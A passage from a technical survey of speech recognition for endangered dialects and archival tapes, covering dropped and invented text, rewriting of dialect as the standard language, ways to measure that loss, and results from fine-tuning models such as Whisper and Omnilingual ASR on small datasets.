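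In a smaller set of 16 whispered dictations, two of the recognisers dropped at least the last three words of four clips. Mansoor and colleagues note that a dropped ending "leaves no visible gap in the text".

A recogniser can also lose speech because of its language setting. The same researchers joined English clips to clips in other languages. With only English selected, Whisper and two commercial systems lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of the recordings, leaving it out or writing other text in its place. With both languages selected, they lost it in 33% to 46%. This matters for tapes where a linguist asks questions in English and the speaker answers in a dialect, or where one person moves between the two, as Jimmie Barker did with English and Muruwari. The archive often can't select both, because the dialect is not on the recogniser's list of languages.

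An error rate counts a missing passage as a number of deleted words, and *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) explains that these cannot be told apart reliably from ordinary slips. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of a text with eleven sentences of similar length, where losing a whole sentence produces the same 9% error rate as a slip in every eleventh word. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), missing words made up about 37% of a recogniser's errors on non-standard British English and added words about 4%, although over half of the missing words were small grammatical ones.

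### Speech the recogniser does not know

Zolkepli's counts of invented text and both activation repairs concern sound without speech. Such tests are easy to score because any text the recogniser produces is wrong. Only someone who understands a little-known dialect can tell when the recogniser has invented text over speech in it, and there is much less evidence about these errors.

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 recognisers on English recordings ranging from audiobooks to air-traffic control. A language model compared each transcript with the reference and labelled the inventions. For Whisper large-v3, the rate of invention was 0.3% on audiobooks, 10.1% on meetings and 17.6% on air-traffic speech. Rates were higher for recordings that differed more from audiobooks, by a numerical measure of how a recogniser represents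 them (a correlation of 0.91).

The labels are rough, since the language model agreed with a human judge 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. It also labelled 22.7% of a CTC model's transcripts of meetings as containing inventions, which is hard to reconcile with the handful that Sayed and colleagues found. They counted only fluent text, and Atwany and colleagues may have included a good deal of garble. The trend is still plausible, but all the evidence for it is in English, and a dialect absent from the training data would differ more from that data than any of these recordings do.

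*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct test on other languages. The researchers trained small recognisers on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, and native speakers of each language compared samples of the output with the audio. The speakers found endless loops in 14 of the 19 languages. In one Soga recording from Uganda, Whisper began correctly and then wrote "emiti" over a hundred times. In an automatic count over the full test sets, loops appeared in 1.2% of utterances for Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version, and 0.6% for the larger Whisper-Small. There were almost none for the CTC models, and the rate was only 0.01% for an Omnilingual ASR model with a text-generating decoder.

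Loops are easy to spot in any language, but a failure in Luganda was more serious. Olufemi and colleagues trained a Whisper model on Luganda without the marker that specifies which language to write. For 124 of 638 test recordings, it produced runaway English more than three times as long as the correct transcript. Shorter training raised the count to 192, so the cause was not too much training on a small set of recordings. A model they trained with a different recipe had a word error rate of 24.9%, so Luganda itself was not the obstacle. Whisper has no marker for most endangered languages, so an archive that adapts it to one will have to deal with the same problem.

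The GDELT Project, which analyses the world's news media, compared five models on a 2011 Ethiopian news broadcast in Amharic. The sound had some distortion, echo and birdsong, but a person could understand it easily. Google's Chirp 1 left most of the broadcast blank, and the little text it produced looked more like Oromo, another Ethiopian language. Chirp 2 produced text in the Amharic script, but almost all of it was invented and repetitive. Two versions of Whisper identified the language as Somali and produced Arabic, while a third, large-v3, identified it as Swahili. Setting the language to Amharic did not help.

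The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us* prints part of the output for an Amharic broadcast from the same year. From about the tenth minute to the thirtieth, the first large version of Whisper produced little except requests to subscribe to a channel.

These are single examples with no error rates, and some of the models are now old. They do show that a recogniser can transcribe long stretches of intelligible speech as unrelated text, which no test on silence could show. None of this work measures how often this happens with an endangered dialect, or how often the resulting text is fluent enough to mislead.

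### What an archive can change

The most useful setting is probably voice activity detection, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech so that the recogniser receives only those. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison, Whisper with a detector produced text for 5.24% of the speechless clips, while large-v3 without one did so for about 47%. Their gated repair did slightly better, at 4.09%, but it discarded some real audiobook speech, while the detector discarded none.

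A speech detector that works on clearly read audiobooks may still cut out less clear speech. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind a detector on whispered dictations, the word error rate rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. An archive may be able to avoid much of this loss by making the detector less strict. With the recogniser Qwen3-ASR, a more lenient setting reduced missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%, and the system still wrote nothing on silence. An archive should therefore start with a lenient setting and record the times of everything the detector cuts, so that someone can listen to a sample of the gaps.

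Whisper also has thresholds of its own. For each segment, it estimates the probability that there is no speech, and its filter can discard the text if the estimate is too high. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tried four thresholds with the medium-sized model:

| No-speech threshold | Speechless clips with text | Audiobook clips discarded | Word error rate on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% | 5.8% |
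| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 (default) | 29.5% | 0.14% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% | 5.5% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 more than halves the number of invented passages and does little harm to transcripts of clear English. With large-v3, though, going from 0.6 to 0.5 barely helped (about 47% to 46%). The standard filter is also weaker than the one in this table, because it discards a segment only if the model also has low confidence in the words. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper often assigns high confidence to passages it invents, so the filter keeps them. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a common program for running models on servers, offers none of Whisper's thresholds and so lacks the filter.

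The evidence on segment length is less direct. A long segment is more likely to contain pauses, but cutting at every short pause can lose words. When Mansoor and colleagues made Zoom's recogniser wait for 5 seconds of silence instead of 0.6 before ending a segment, the missing words in whispered speech fell from 27.6% to 21.2%. A little silence around the speech seems harmless for the standard models. With two seconds of room tone on each side of a phrase, large-v3 recovered 68.5% of the phrases instead of 69.8%, though the quiet Malay model fell from 41.1% to 35.4%. Whisper works in 30-second windows, and the Omnilingual ASR models that Olufemi and colleagues used cannot take clips longer than 40 seconds. Within those limits, it seems safest to cut at the longer pauses and leave a second or two of silence at each end.

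## Dialect rewritten as the standard language

In normalisation, the recogniser writes text in the right place and at the right length but replaces the dialect with the standard language. The result often reads better than a faithful transcript. A speech detector can stop a recogniser from producing text during silence, but it has no effect on normalisation.

Normalisation can preserve a speaker's meaning while changing her grammar. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* tested Whisper's large-v3 model on half an hour of conversation from mock clinical interviews. One woman, describing her morning, said *Dänn han i mi aazoge* ("then I got dressed"), using the perfect, the only past tense in Swiss German. Whisper wrote *Dann zog ich mich an*, which means the same but is in the preterite, although it had kept the perfect two sentences earlier. A linguist working from the transcript would conclude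 that she switches between two past tenses.

An ordinary mishearing changes the meaning. Whisper turned the *Forchbahn*, a Zurich train line, into the *Furchtbahn*, or "fright train". In a hallucination, Whisper adds words that have no basis in the recording. While an interviewee was talking about her mother's death, it added "My wife, whom I loved so much".

Translation is hard to distinguish from normalisation because both can keep the meaning. In Swiss German, *lässig* means "nice", but in Standard German it means "casual", so Whisper replaced it with *toll*, as a good translator would. The two differ mostly in what the reader expects. Readers know that a translation is in another language, but they take normalised text for a record of the dialect.

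Normalisation can also be a mishearing, as when *lannert* becomes *lantern* and the reader loses the dialect word and gets the wrong object. Changing *lapolis* to *la police* removes a piece of Creole grammar, but the reader still learns that the speaker mentioned the police.

### What the training text teaches

Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and no spoken standard. Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues (2024) note in *Whispering in Norwegian* that one dialect corpus has 38 pronunciations of the word for "who", which Bokmål spells *hvem* and Nynorsk *kven*. Training makes a speech recognition model more likely to output the text paired with each sound in its training data. If Bokmål subtitles are paired with speakers from all over the country, *hvem* becomes the most likely output for all 38 pronunciations.

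A recogniser can also learn from its training data to change grammar and wording. Kummervold and colleagues first trained the National Library of Norway's recogniser on about 22,000 hours of audio, of which 16,518 came with television subtitles. The subtitles followed the speech so loosely that a word-for-word transcript would have differed from them in around 30% of words.

Whisper probably learned to turn Swiss German into Standard German from subtitled Swiss broadcasts, although OpenAI does not list Swiss German among the model's languages. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Whisper transcribed the title music of a Swiss programme as "Untertitel von SWISS TXT", a subtitling company's credit. This suggests that its training data included Swiss broadcasts with Standard German subtitles.

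Human transcribers can also rewrite dialect as the standard language. Heuser and colleagues wrote 17 tests to find places where one transcript of African American English had a dialect construction and another had the standard one. They suspect that transcribers at the company Rev tend to write the standard form, and that the recogniser trained on their transcripts does too, although the differences between pairs of transcripts did not form a neat pattern.

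If a dialect is missing from the training data, the decoder outputs the nearest word in its vocabulary, as with *lantern*. Either way, nothing in the output marks the change. *Dann zog ich mich an* is correct German, so any spelling checker would accept it. Scoring it against a Standard German reference would not expose the change either, because the word error rate counts the sentence as correct if the reference also uses the preterite, and as an ordinary error if the reference uses the perfect.

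### One sentence from Middle Franconia

Measuring the change requires a record of both the speaker's words and their standard-language equivalents. The dialects with such measurements all have more speakers than Louisiana Creole or Ikema, but some of the measurements are detailed. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* introduces Betthupferl, a dataset with four hours of radio stories for young children. Nineteen professional speakers read them in their native Franconian, Bavarian or Swabian dialects. The dataset also includes half an hour of similar stories in Standard German.

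An annotator wrote every dialect sentence twice, once in a spelling that follows the pronunciation and once in Standard German. On average, the two versions differ in 57% of words and 24% of characters. A recogniser that produced the Standard German version perfectly would therefore have more than half its words marked wrong if scored against the dialect version.

In one sentence from Middle Franconia, a character orders everyone to spread out and look for Mathilda's coin, and threatens trouble if they don't. The table compares the dialect version with Whisper's output.

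| Dialect version | Literal meaning | Whisper large-v3 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofort alle | at once all | Sofort alle | Nothing |
| ausschwärma | spread out | Ausschwärmer | The verb became a noun, "swarmers" |
| und da Mathilda ihr | and the Mathilda her | und der Mathilda ihr | Standard article, dialect grammar |
| Geldstückle sung | coin search | Geldstück lesung | The ending *-le* moved to the next word, which now reads "reading" |
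| sonst zach ich eich | else show I you | Sonst zeig ich euch | Standard forms |
| wo da Bartl an Most hoid | where the Barthel the cider fetches | wo der Badl den Most holt | Standard forms and a garbled name, but the same idiom |

Whisper kept more of the dialect than one might expect. It preserved the dialect's "the Mathilda her coin", where the annotator's Standard German version has *Mathildas Geldstück* ("Mathilda's coin"). It also kept the idiom about Barthel and the cider, which the annotator replaced with *wo es langgeht* (roughly "how things are done").

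Whisper preserved the dialect's sounds much less well than its grammar. Ten of its 19 words differ from the dialect version. A German reader would probably question three of them, *Ausschwärmer*, *lesung* and *Badl*. The other seven are ordinary German words that fit the sentence, and nothing in the transcript suggests that the speaker said *zach* and *eich* rather than *zeig* and *euch*. The sentence combines dialect grammar with standard sounds, so it looks like the informal speech of someone with hardly any dialect.

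### What survived across the dataset

Whisper large-v3 did best of the recognisers the team tested. Scored against the Standard German versions, it got 31% of words wrong on the dialect recordings, compared with 9% on the Standard German ones. The character error rates were 16% and 3%. The recordings are professional readings for broadcast, so a field tape would probably be harder to transcribe.

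The researchers then sorted the words in 305 sentences by how the dialect and Standard German versions differed. For each type of difference, they checked whether Whisper had produced the standard form, an acceptable alternative or an error. The table gives the main types. Some words belong to more than one, and rounding affects the totals.

| Difference between the two versions | Share of words | Whisper wrote the standard form | Acceptable alternative | Error |
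|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Sound or word ending | 47% | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Where words divide | 4% | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Article before a name | 3% | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| Choice of word or phrase | 2% | 8% | 30% | 63% |
| Verb phrase | 1% | 13% | 23% | 63% |
| Word order | 1% | 0% | 82% | 18% |

The acceptable alternatives include many dialect constructions that informal German also allows, such as an article before a name, and much of this grammar therefore survived. But where the dialect used a different word or phrase, Whisper made an error 63% of the time. These differences affect only about 2% of words (about 80 in the sample), but 23% of sentences contain at least one. A dictionary maker would also want these dialect words and phrases most from the tapes.

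The 75% in the second row looks like a success because the researchers were testing translation into Standard German. For an archive that wants dialect spelling, those replacements are errors. The row covers 47% of the words, so Whisper replaced the dialect form with the standard one in roughly a third of all words, and the researchers scored each replacement as correct.

The CTC models stayed closer to the dialect. The larger XLS-R model's output had a character error rate of 26% against the dialect versions and 33% against the Standard German ones, though its word error rates against the two were nearly the same. With about a quarter of its characters wrong, this output was not a good dialect transcript either, but someone who knows German would notice more of its errors.

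### Dialect words in Bengali

In *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (2025) counted dialect words directly. Their dataset, Ben-10, has 78 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from 394 speakers of ten regional Bengali dialects. Thirty-four annotators transcribed it over 14 months, and linguists checked their work.

For each region, a linguist chose five to ten sentences containing about 50 dialect words in total. The researchers then checked by hand how two recognisers transcribed these words. The first was Tugstugi, a version of Whisper that had won a competition for standard Bengali, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on Ben-10. A word counted as correct only if the recogniser wrote it exactly as the annotators had.

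Before fine-tuning, the recogniser captured between 1.4% and 9% of the dialect words, depending on the region. Afterwards it captured between 16% and 53%. The word error rate gives a rather different picture, as these four regions show:

| Region | Word error rate before | Word error rate after | Dialect words captured before | Dialect words captured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangail | 49% | 36% | 7.5% | 47.1% |
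| Sylhet | 87% | 75% | 9.0% | 53.0% |
| Barishal | 81% | 67% | 1.4% | 40.0% |
| Kishoreganj | 92% | 86% | 4.4% | 15.6% |

The original recogniser had a word error rate of 49% for Tangail, by far the lowest of the ten regions, but it captured fewer than one in twelve of the sampled dialect words. The word error rate mostly reflects the vocabulary that Tangail shares with standard Bengali. After fine-tuning, the recogniser's error rate was still twice as high for Sylhet as for Tangail, but it captured a slightly larger share of Sylhet's dialect words.

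With about 50 words per region, a figure near 50% could easily be off by 14 percentage points, so the ranking of the regions is unreliable. The direction of the change is much more certain, because the share rose in all ten regions.

When the original recogniser missed a dialect word, it often wrote nothing or a similar-sounding standard word. In Barishal, both the original and fine-tuned recognisers wrote *bairaiya* as *baire*, the standard word for "outside". In Chittagong, the original recogniser left out *harap*, and the fine-tuned one wrote *khala*, a standard word for an aunt. Many of the fine-tuned recogniser's other mistakes were closer to the sounds of the dialect, even when they weren't words.

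A transcription service built for the right language can still rewrite dialect as the standard language. *Between Speech and Text* (Wrigglesworth, 2026), a conference abstract, describes a comparison of two services on 50 interviews from the Korean Memories Project, which collects interviews with South Koreans aged eighty and over. ClovaNote is built for Korean, while TurboScribe is based on Whisper. They left out different things and made different types of errors, but both consistently normalised dialect, removed hesitations and repetitions, and restructured what people said into a more coherent story. The abstract does not report how often these changes occurred.

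### When a speaker uses two languages

Speech recognition can similarly replace one language with another when a speaker mixes the two. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition in the Research on Multilingualism*, Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher and Asselborn (2025) ran Whisper on interviews with Polish-German bilinguals from the LangGener collection. One speaker, talking in Polish about children's legal entitlement to something, uses the German phrases *Rechtsanspruch* ("legal entitlement") and *Recht da drauf* ("a right to it"). Whisper transcribed the second phrase as *prawo na szpruch*. *Prawo* is Polish for "right", but *szpruch* is not a Polish word. It is the end of *Rechtsanspruch* in Polish spelling.

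The same speaker complains that "they" send more and more children into one group, using the German *schicken* for "send". Whisper wrote *szczypią*, which is Polish for "they pinch". It then correctly translated *in eine Gruppe* ("into a group") as *w jednej grupie*. A reader would think the speaker had said, in slightly odd Polish, that somebody pinches children, and would have no reason to suspect that half the sentence was in German.

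Whisper merged the languages in this way relatively rarely, and more often kept the German but misspelt it. Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher and Asselborn still consider translated or missing German more serious, because misspellings are easy to detect.

In one interview, the large model misidentified the language as Yiddish and transcribed it as such. A smaller model transcribed the same passage in a mixture of several languages. The researchers had let Whisper detect the language automatically, and they suspect that frequent switching and unclear speech in the first few seconds caused the error. If so, the transcript can depend on where an archive cuts the recording.

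An archivist can prevent the recogniser from misidentifying the language by setting it by hand. If the dialect is not on the recogniser's list, the obvious substitute is the nearest standard language, so the Betthupferl team had to set every model to German. This rules out Yiddish, but it also sets the recogniser to write standard German.

### When standard output is the right output

Many speakers expect transcripts in the standard language. Swiss German speakers generally write Standard German, so a Swiss secretary taking minutes would turn dialect into Standard German much as Whisper does. Norwegians expect minutes and subtitles in Bokmål or Nynorsk, whatever dialect the speaker used. Akeret, a former lecturer in archive management, considers Standard German the right output for indexing Swiss recordings and making them accessible.

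Rewriting dialect as the standard language also helps with search, because someone looking for a word in Norwegian recordings can type one spelling instead of dozens. Wrigglesworth considers both Korean services good enough for indexing. Other software benefits too. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) tested programs that sort German speech by topic or by what the speaker wants. On Swiss German, programs trained on written text did better the closer the recogniser's output came to Standard German.

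In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?*, 28 native speakers of German or Swiss German rated Whisper's sentences 4.36 out of 5 for meaning and 4.39 for fluency. They compared the sentences with the researchers' Standard German translation, not with the Swiss German recording, so the ratings could measure how well Whisper translated but not whether dialect forms were lost. Some of the sentences were also badly wrong. Whisper changed "something small" for dinner to "something huge", and a quarter past six to 4.15.

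Normalised output therefore seems legitimate if the archive has chosen a standard-language rendering and readers know that they are reading one. The archive must also keep the recording, and somebody who knows both varieties should check the meaning. A search index needs less checking than a text that people will quote, but a search for a dialect form such as *lannert* will find nothing in a normalised index.

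The harm depends on how many people still speak the dialect. Swiss German has around five million speakers, so a linguist who wants to know how people say "I got dressed" can ask one of them. But a tape of one of the last speakers of a language may be the only evidence for a word. If the only transcript is normalised, readers who can't follow the recording can't recover the original word.

### How to measure the loss

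Dialect-word recall is the simplest measure, and it is essentially what Dipto and colleagues used:

dialect-word recall = dialect words transcribed in an accepted dialect form / dialect words in the sample

The sample has to come from a human transcript in dialect spelling, and the accepted forms are the variants on the archive's word list.

Recall measures how many dialect words the recogniser kept, but not what it wrote in place of the rest. To find that out, an archive needs paired references, a dialect version and a standard version of the same passage. Each dialect word can then be classed as kept, replaced with the standard form, replaced with something else, or left out. In the Franconian sentence, nine words have a distinct dialect form, not counting the name Bartl. Whisper kept none of them, so recall is zero. It replaced seven with the standard form and two with something else.

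Transcribers of parliamentary speech in Norway have paired dialect words with standard equivalents on a large scale. According to *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022), they wrote both forms whenever a speaker used a non-standard word, and kept lists to treat each word consistently. However, they were correcting drafts from a Google recogniser that could write only Bokmål. They were trained linguists and philologists, and a second person reviewed the work, but such a draft could still lead a transcriber to miss a dialect form.

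A reference in the standard language can't by itself measure how much dialect is lost. Akeret's best fully retrained model had a word error rate of 25.6% on Swiss German against Standard German references, which fell to 13.8% after Akeret excluded valid differences in tense, word order and Swiss spelling. This correction is sensible for a translation, but it excludes changes from perfect to preterite, which a grammarian would count as errors. Akeret also trained an ordinary Whisper model on the test recordings, without any other Swiss German data, and its error rate was 13.9% before any such correction. Models that had already been trained on dialect did worse in the same experiment. Akeret concludes that the test mainly rewards matching the style of its references.

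A reference transcript has to preserve the dialect features that matter for the archive. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, used interviews whose transcripts keep dialect grammar but standardise the spelling. If a speaker says *they walking too fast*, the transcript has no *are*, so adding one counts as an error. If a speaker pronounces *test* as *tes*, the transcript still has *test*, so writing *tes* also counts as an error. In a first look at the output, one of the CTC models often wrote *tes* for *test* and *dat* for *that*.

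All five recognisers in that study did worse when the speaker left out *is* or *are*. In utterances chosen to isolate the effect, the word error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher without the verb than with it. Adding one word to an eight-word utterance would raise its error rate by 12.5 points, so recognisers that "corrected" the grammar by inserting the verb could produce a difference of this size. Mojarad and Tang did not examine the recognisers' output in those places, though, so other errors may be responsible. Larger models and models with more training data made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the missing verb was no smaller.

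A better test would count how often the recogniser adds the verb where the speaker left it out, and how often it drops the verb where the speaker said it. The second count matters because dialect speakers often use standard forms too. A recogniser fine-tuned on dialect transcripts could score well on recall of dialect forms by writing them everywhere, including where the speaker used the standard form.

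In some languages, the ordinary spelling doesn't show when a dialect's pronunciation has been lost. *SHAMS* gives the example of the Levantine Arabic word for "I can". City speakers pronounce its second consonant as a catch in the throat, rural speakers as *k* and Bedouin speakers as *g*, but the Arabic spelling is the same for all three. The dataset therefore adds a phonetic transcription to the ordinary text. An archive with a similar script would need to add one for at least part of its sample to check whether pronunciation is preserved.

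Arabic also has software that rates how dialectal a written sentence is. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) used one such scale, the Arabic Level of Dialectness, to compare collections of transcribed speech, and a native speaker's checks suggested it was fairly accurate. Comparing its ratings of human and machine transcripts of the same tape could give a quick estimate of normalisation, although they did not try this. It would miss pronunciation differences that the spelling doesn't show, and few endangered dialects have enough written text to build such a tool.

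With any method, it helps to report results for words, sounds and grammar separately. The Franconian sentence scores zero out of nine for dialect forms, but a linguist studying possessives could still use it.

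## Choosing and adapting a recogniser

A general recogniser such as Whisper is the easiest for an archive to try because it needs no transcripts or training, but it is also the least accurate option for most endangered dialects. An archive can instead use a model built for more than a thousand languages, or train a model further on a few hours of its own transcripts. It can also leave the dialect untranscribed and use a recogniser only for the more widely spoken language on the same tape, such as English, French or Indonesian.

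### General models

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 28 freely available models on 50 languages that have little recorded speech, with 25 short clips of each. It capped each clip's character error rate at 100%, so a repetition loop counts as one complete failure. Most models that list up to a hundred supported languages got between 50% and 85% of characters wrong. Whisper large-v3 averaged 32.4% on the 17 tested languages it lists as supported and 59.6% on the others.

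Some of Whisper's output had nothing to do with the recording. For a Khasi reading about Jacob and Leah, from north-east India, it produced only "Kami berterima kasih kerana menonton", which is Malay for "Thank you for watching". An archivist who reads neither Khasi nor Malay would have no reason to doubt it.

A few of the newer general-purpose language models that accept audio do better than Whisper. The two smaller versions of Google's Gemma 4 got 39.8% and 43.5% of characters wrong when the prompt named the language, and about 8 points more when it didn't. The largest version got 2.2% wrong on English, Spanish, French and German, but 72.9% on the 50 languages, and it wrote Finnish as Arabic or Spanish. Twelve of the 50 are not on any model's list of languages, including Swiss German, Gronings (from the northern Netherlands) and Lule Sami. Every model Zolkepli compared, including Gemma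 4, got at least 46% of characters wrong on those twelve.

Other tests of such models had similar results. *LoASR-Bench* (2026) covers 25 languages and reports that Qwen3-Omni, one of these models, did much better than Whisper. The models still often used the wrong script or mistook the language, and they made far more errors in languages with less than an hour of data. *Hard to Be Heard* (2026) reports that two older Qwen models both did worse than CTC models on Archi and Rutul, endangered languages of the Caucasus, even after training on them.

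### Models for more than a thousand languages

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had a recogniser before. Its accuracy in a language depends heavily on how much transcribed speech the developers had. *Omnilingual ASR* reports that the largest model's character error rate averages 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours, but 18.0% for the 546 languages with less than 10 hours, where an endangered dialect would normally fall. Only 195 of those 546 have a rate below 10%.

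The type of recording matters as much as the language. The developers commissioned new recordings of spontaneous, often noisy speech, and trained one version of the model without them. Thirteen of the languages in the new recordings were also in the older training data, much of which consists of clear recordings of people reading aloud. On the new recordings in those thirteen languages, the version trained without them got 39.5% of characters wrong, compared with 11.5% for the version trained on them. A dialect's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that the model will accurately transcribe noisy, spontaneous conversation in it.

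Independent tests also found higher error rates. Olufemi and colleagues ran the largest Omnilingual model on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages and got an average word error rate of 52.3%. That was the best result for any model that covered all 19 and was used without further training. On the 16 languages that Meta's older MMS model also covers, the two models tied at 47.8%. In Zolkepli's test, the Omnilingual models got 28% to 32% of characters wrong across 50 languages. One of them, a CTC model, got 22.9% wrong on the 38 languages that at least one model lists as supported, but 46.5% wrong on the 12 that no model lists.

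Omnilingual ASR has a separate model for languages outside its list. The user supplies up to ten short recordings with their transcripts, and the decoder processes these before transcribing the new recording, so the model needs no retraining. On 32 languages that the developers had kept out of training, this model got 14.4% of characters wrong with ten examples, compared with 26.3% for a CTC model without examples.

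This is a remarkable result for ten clips, but an archive should expect less. Half of the 32 languages were well-resourced ones such as German, and closely related languages stayed in the training data. The examples also came from the same collection as each test recording. An archive could do the same by taking examples from the tape it wants to transcribe, but it would need someone who can transcribe ten sentences of it. In a related experiment, examples close in meaning to the new sentence led to up to 11% fewer errors than random ones.

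### Fine-tuning on a few hours

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of transcribed recordings. Zolkepli fine-tuned 24 models on at most 1,000 clips per language, or about 98 minutes on average, and all of them improved. The best, the largest Omnilingual CTC model, reached a character error rate of 9.5% across the 50 languages and 11.7% on the twelve that are not on any model's list of supported languages. More than a third of its words still contained an error, and Zolkepli describes output of this quality as a draft to correct.

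Zolkepli also varied the amount of data. The table gives character error rates for two of the models.

| Clips per language (at most) | Average speech per language | Whisper large-v3-turbo | Qwen3-ASR 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 54.6% | 60.9% |
| 25 | 2 minutes | 32.3% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 22.4% | 28.4% |
| 500 | 50 minutes | 15.9% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 | 98 minutes | 14.3% | 18.2% |
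| 4,000 | 5.6 hours | 12.8% | 15.3% |

Fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech more than halved the recogniser's errors. If an hour of field recording takes 40 hours to transcribe, ten minutes would take about a working day and 98 minutes about 65 hours. An archive can therefore find out with little transcription work whether fine-tuning is worth pursuing.

The table probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the test clips came from the same collections as the training clips. Zolkepli could check this properly in only four languages. On recordings from a different collection, the median model kept 79% of its improvement. *BuzzASR* (2026), which describes over a hundred single-language versions of Whisper, also warns that adapted models may do badly on other kinds of recording.

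The best models to start from were CTC models. After fine-tuning, their median character error rate was 12.0%, compared with 14.8% for Whisper and similar designs and 17.8% for those built around a language model. CTC output also tends to stay closer to the dialect, which is another reason to try a CTC model first. But the CTC models in this test were also developed using the most languages, so their design may not be the only reason for their lower error rates.

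Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at English. After training on the 50 languages, the median model's character error rate on English, Spanish, French and German rose by 5.7 percentage points. Zolkepli then tested the models on synthetic clips that mixed English into Gujarati, Burmese or Tajik. The median model wrote 12% of the English words in English before training and 1% afterwards. It dropped the rest or spelled them in the other language's script. An archive whose tapes contain a linguist's questions in English should keep the original model for those passages.

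### Which recordings to transcribe first

If an archive can pay for only a few hours of transcription, it has to choose which tapes to transcribe. Mahmudi and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with Easper, a tool they developed at the University of Melbourne. Easper prepares a linguist's existing transcripts for training and fine-tunes a small version of Whisper on free cloud computers. They had about 14 hours of Bislama, the national language of Vanuatu, 15 hours of Nafsan and one hour of Nguna. For each language, they added whole recording sessions to the training data a few at a time, in five different orders, and measured how fast the character error rate fell.

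Starting with the cleanest sound, or with the fewest people talking at once, gave mediocre results. The order that tended to do best early on ranked the sessions by how often their words recur:

repetition score = words spoken / (distinct words × duration)

The researchers conclude that Whisper already copes with noise and mainly needs to learn the language's vocabulary and spelling, which it does best from repetition. They advise linguists to start by transcribing repetitive stories with a rich vocabulary, even if the recordings are noisy.

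That advice is plausible, but the score also strongly favours short sessions. Suppose a two-minute session has 200 words, 100 of them distinct, and a twenty-minute story has 2,000 words, 500 of them distinct. The story uses each word four times on average and the short session only twice, yet the story scores 0.2 and the short session 1.0. Part of the benefit may therefore come from mixing many short sessions. An archive also cannot count the words on a tape that nobody has transcribed, so it would have to use the notes on the cover or ask a speaker which tapes contain stories with refrains.

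### Three endangered languages

Čakavian, which linguists have traditionally classed as a dialect of Croatian, has about 50,000 speakers, but some of its local varieties have very few. For *Comparing Kaldi-Based Pipeline Elpis and Whisper for Čakavian Transcription*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 5.7 hours of transcribed speech from five interviews and an audiobook of *The Little Prince*, and they tested their models on three other interviews. The best version of Whisper had an average word error rate of 57.3%. Elpis, an older type of system that they trained from scratch, averaged 130.1% because it added so many words.

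Whisper's median error rate was 35.48%, much lower than its average of 57.3%. Many of the 20-second segments the researchers scored had few errors or none, but others were bad enough to pull up the average. Missing words came to 24.0% of the total and added words to 22.9%, both more than the 17.8% that were wrong. (These add up to 64.7%, which doesn't match the reported average.) Someone correcting such a transcript would need to make a few changes to some passages and redo others from scratch.

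Jones and colleagues trained their best Čakavian model on the interviews alone. When they added the audiobook, an hour and a half of studio reading, and kept the other settings the same, the median error rate rose from 35.48% to 83.33%. The audiobook seems to have been the wrong training data for interviews with background noise and people talking over each other. More data did help in Zolkepli's experiments, where the training and test recordings were alike.

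SENĆOŦEN, the language of the WSÁNEĆ people of Vancouver Island, had 16 fluent speakers in 2022. For *Supporting SENĆOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition*, Geng, Littell and colleagues (2025) started with about four hours of recordings of one speaker. After they cut the silences and set aside a test set, 1.7 hours remained for training. They added 11.6 hours of synthetic speech by having a speech synthesiser read out 27,000 words and sentences from a dictionary. With the synthetic speech and a model of likely word sequences, the recogniser reached a word error rate of 19.34% and a character error rate of 5.09%.

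Those are the best figures here for an endangered language, but the training and test recordings came from the same speaker. The Ikema model, with a character error rate of 14.8%, was also trained largely on one man's speech. The SENĆOŦEN recogniser did much worse on new words, and 57% of the test vocabulary did not occur in the training recordings because the language builds so many forms from each root. Before Geng and colleagues added the synthetic speech, their best CTC model got 15% of familiar words and 55% of unfamiliar words wrong. In the final system, the error rate for unfamiliar words was 26.5%, not counting mistakes over a single accent mark. Linguists are likely to want those words most, because words missing from the existing transcripts may also be missing from the dictionary.

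*WARDEN* (2026), the closest study to an archive's situation, describes a recogniser for Wardaman, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, trained on about six hours of fieldwork recordings that the anthropologist Francesca Merlan began making in 1976. In one example, the correct transcript is *gurruyawan nyangandiya danani yiguyu wurrugu*. A model without this training wrote *kureyawan nangantia nebani ikuyo buruku*, which follows the sounds but not the spelling. The trained model got one letter wrong. In another example, the model without this training wrote *ango* and then *jili* over and over.

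### Averages that hide a failure

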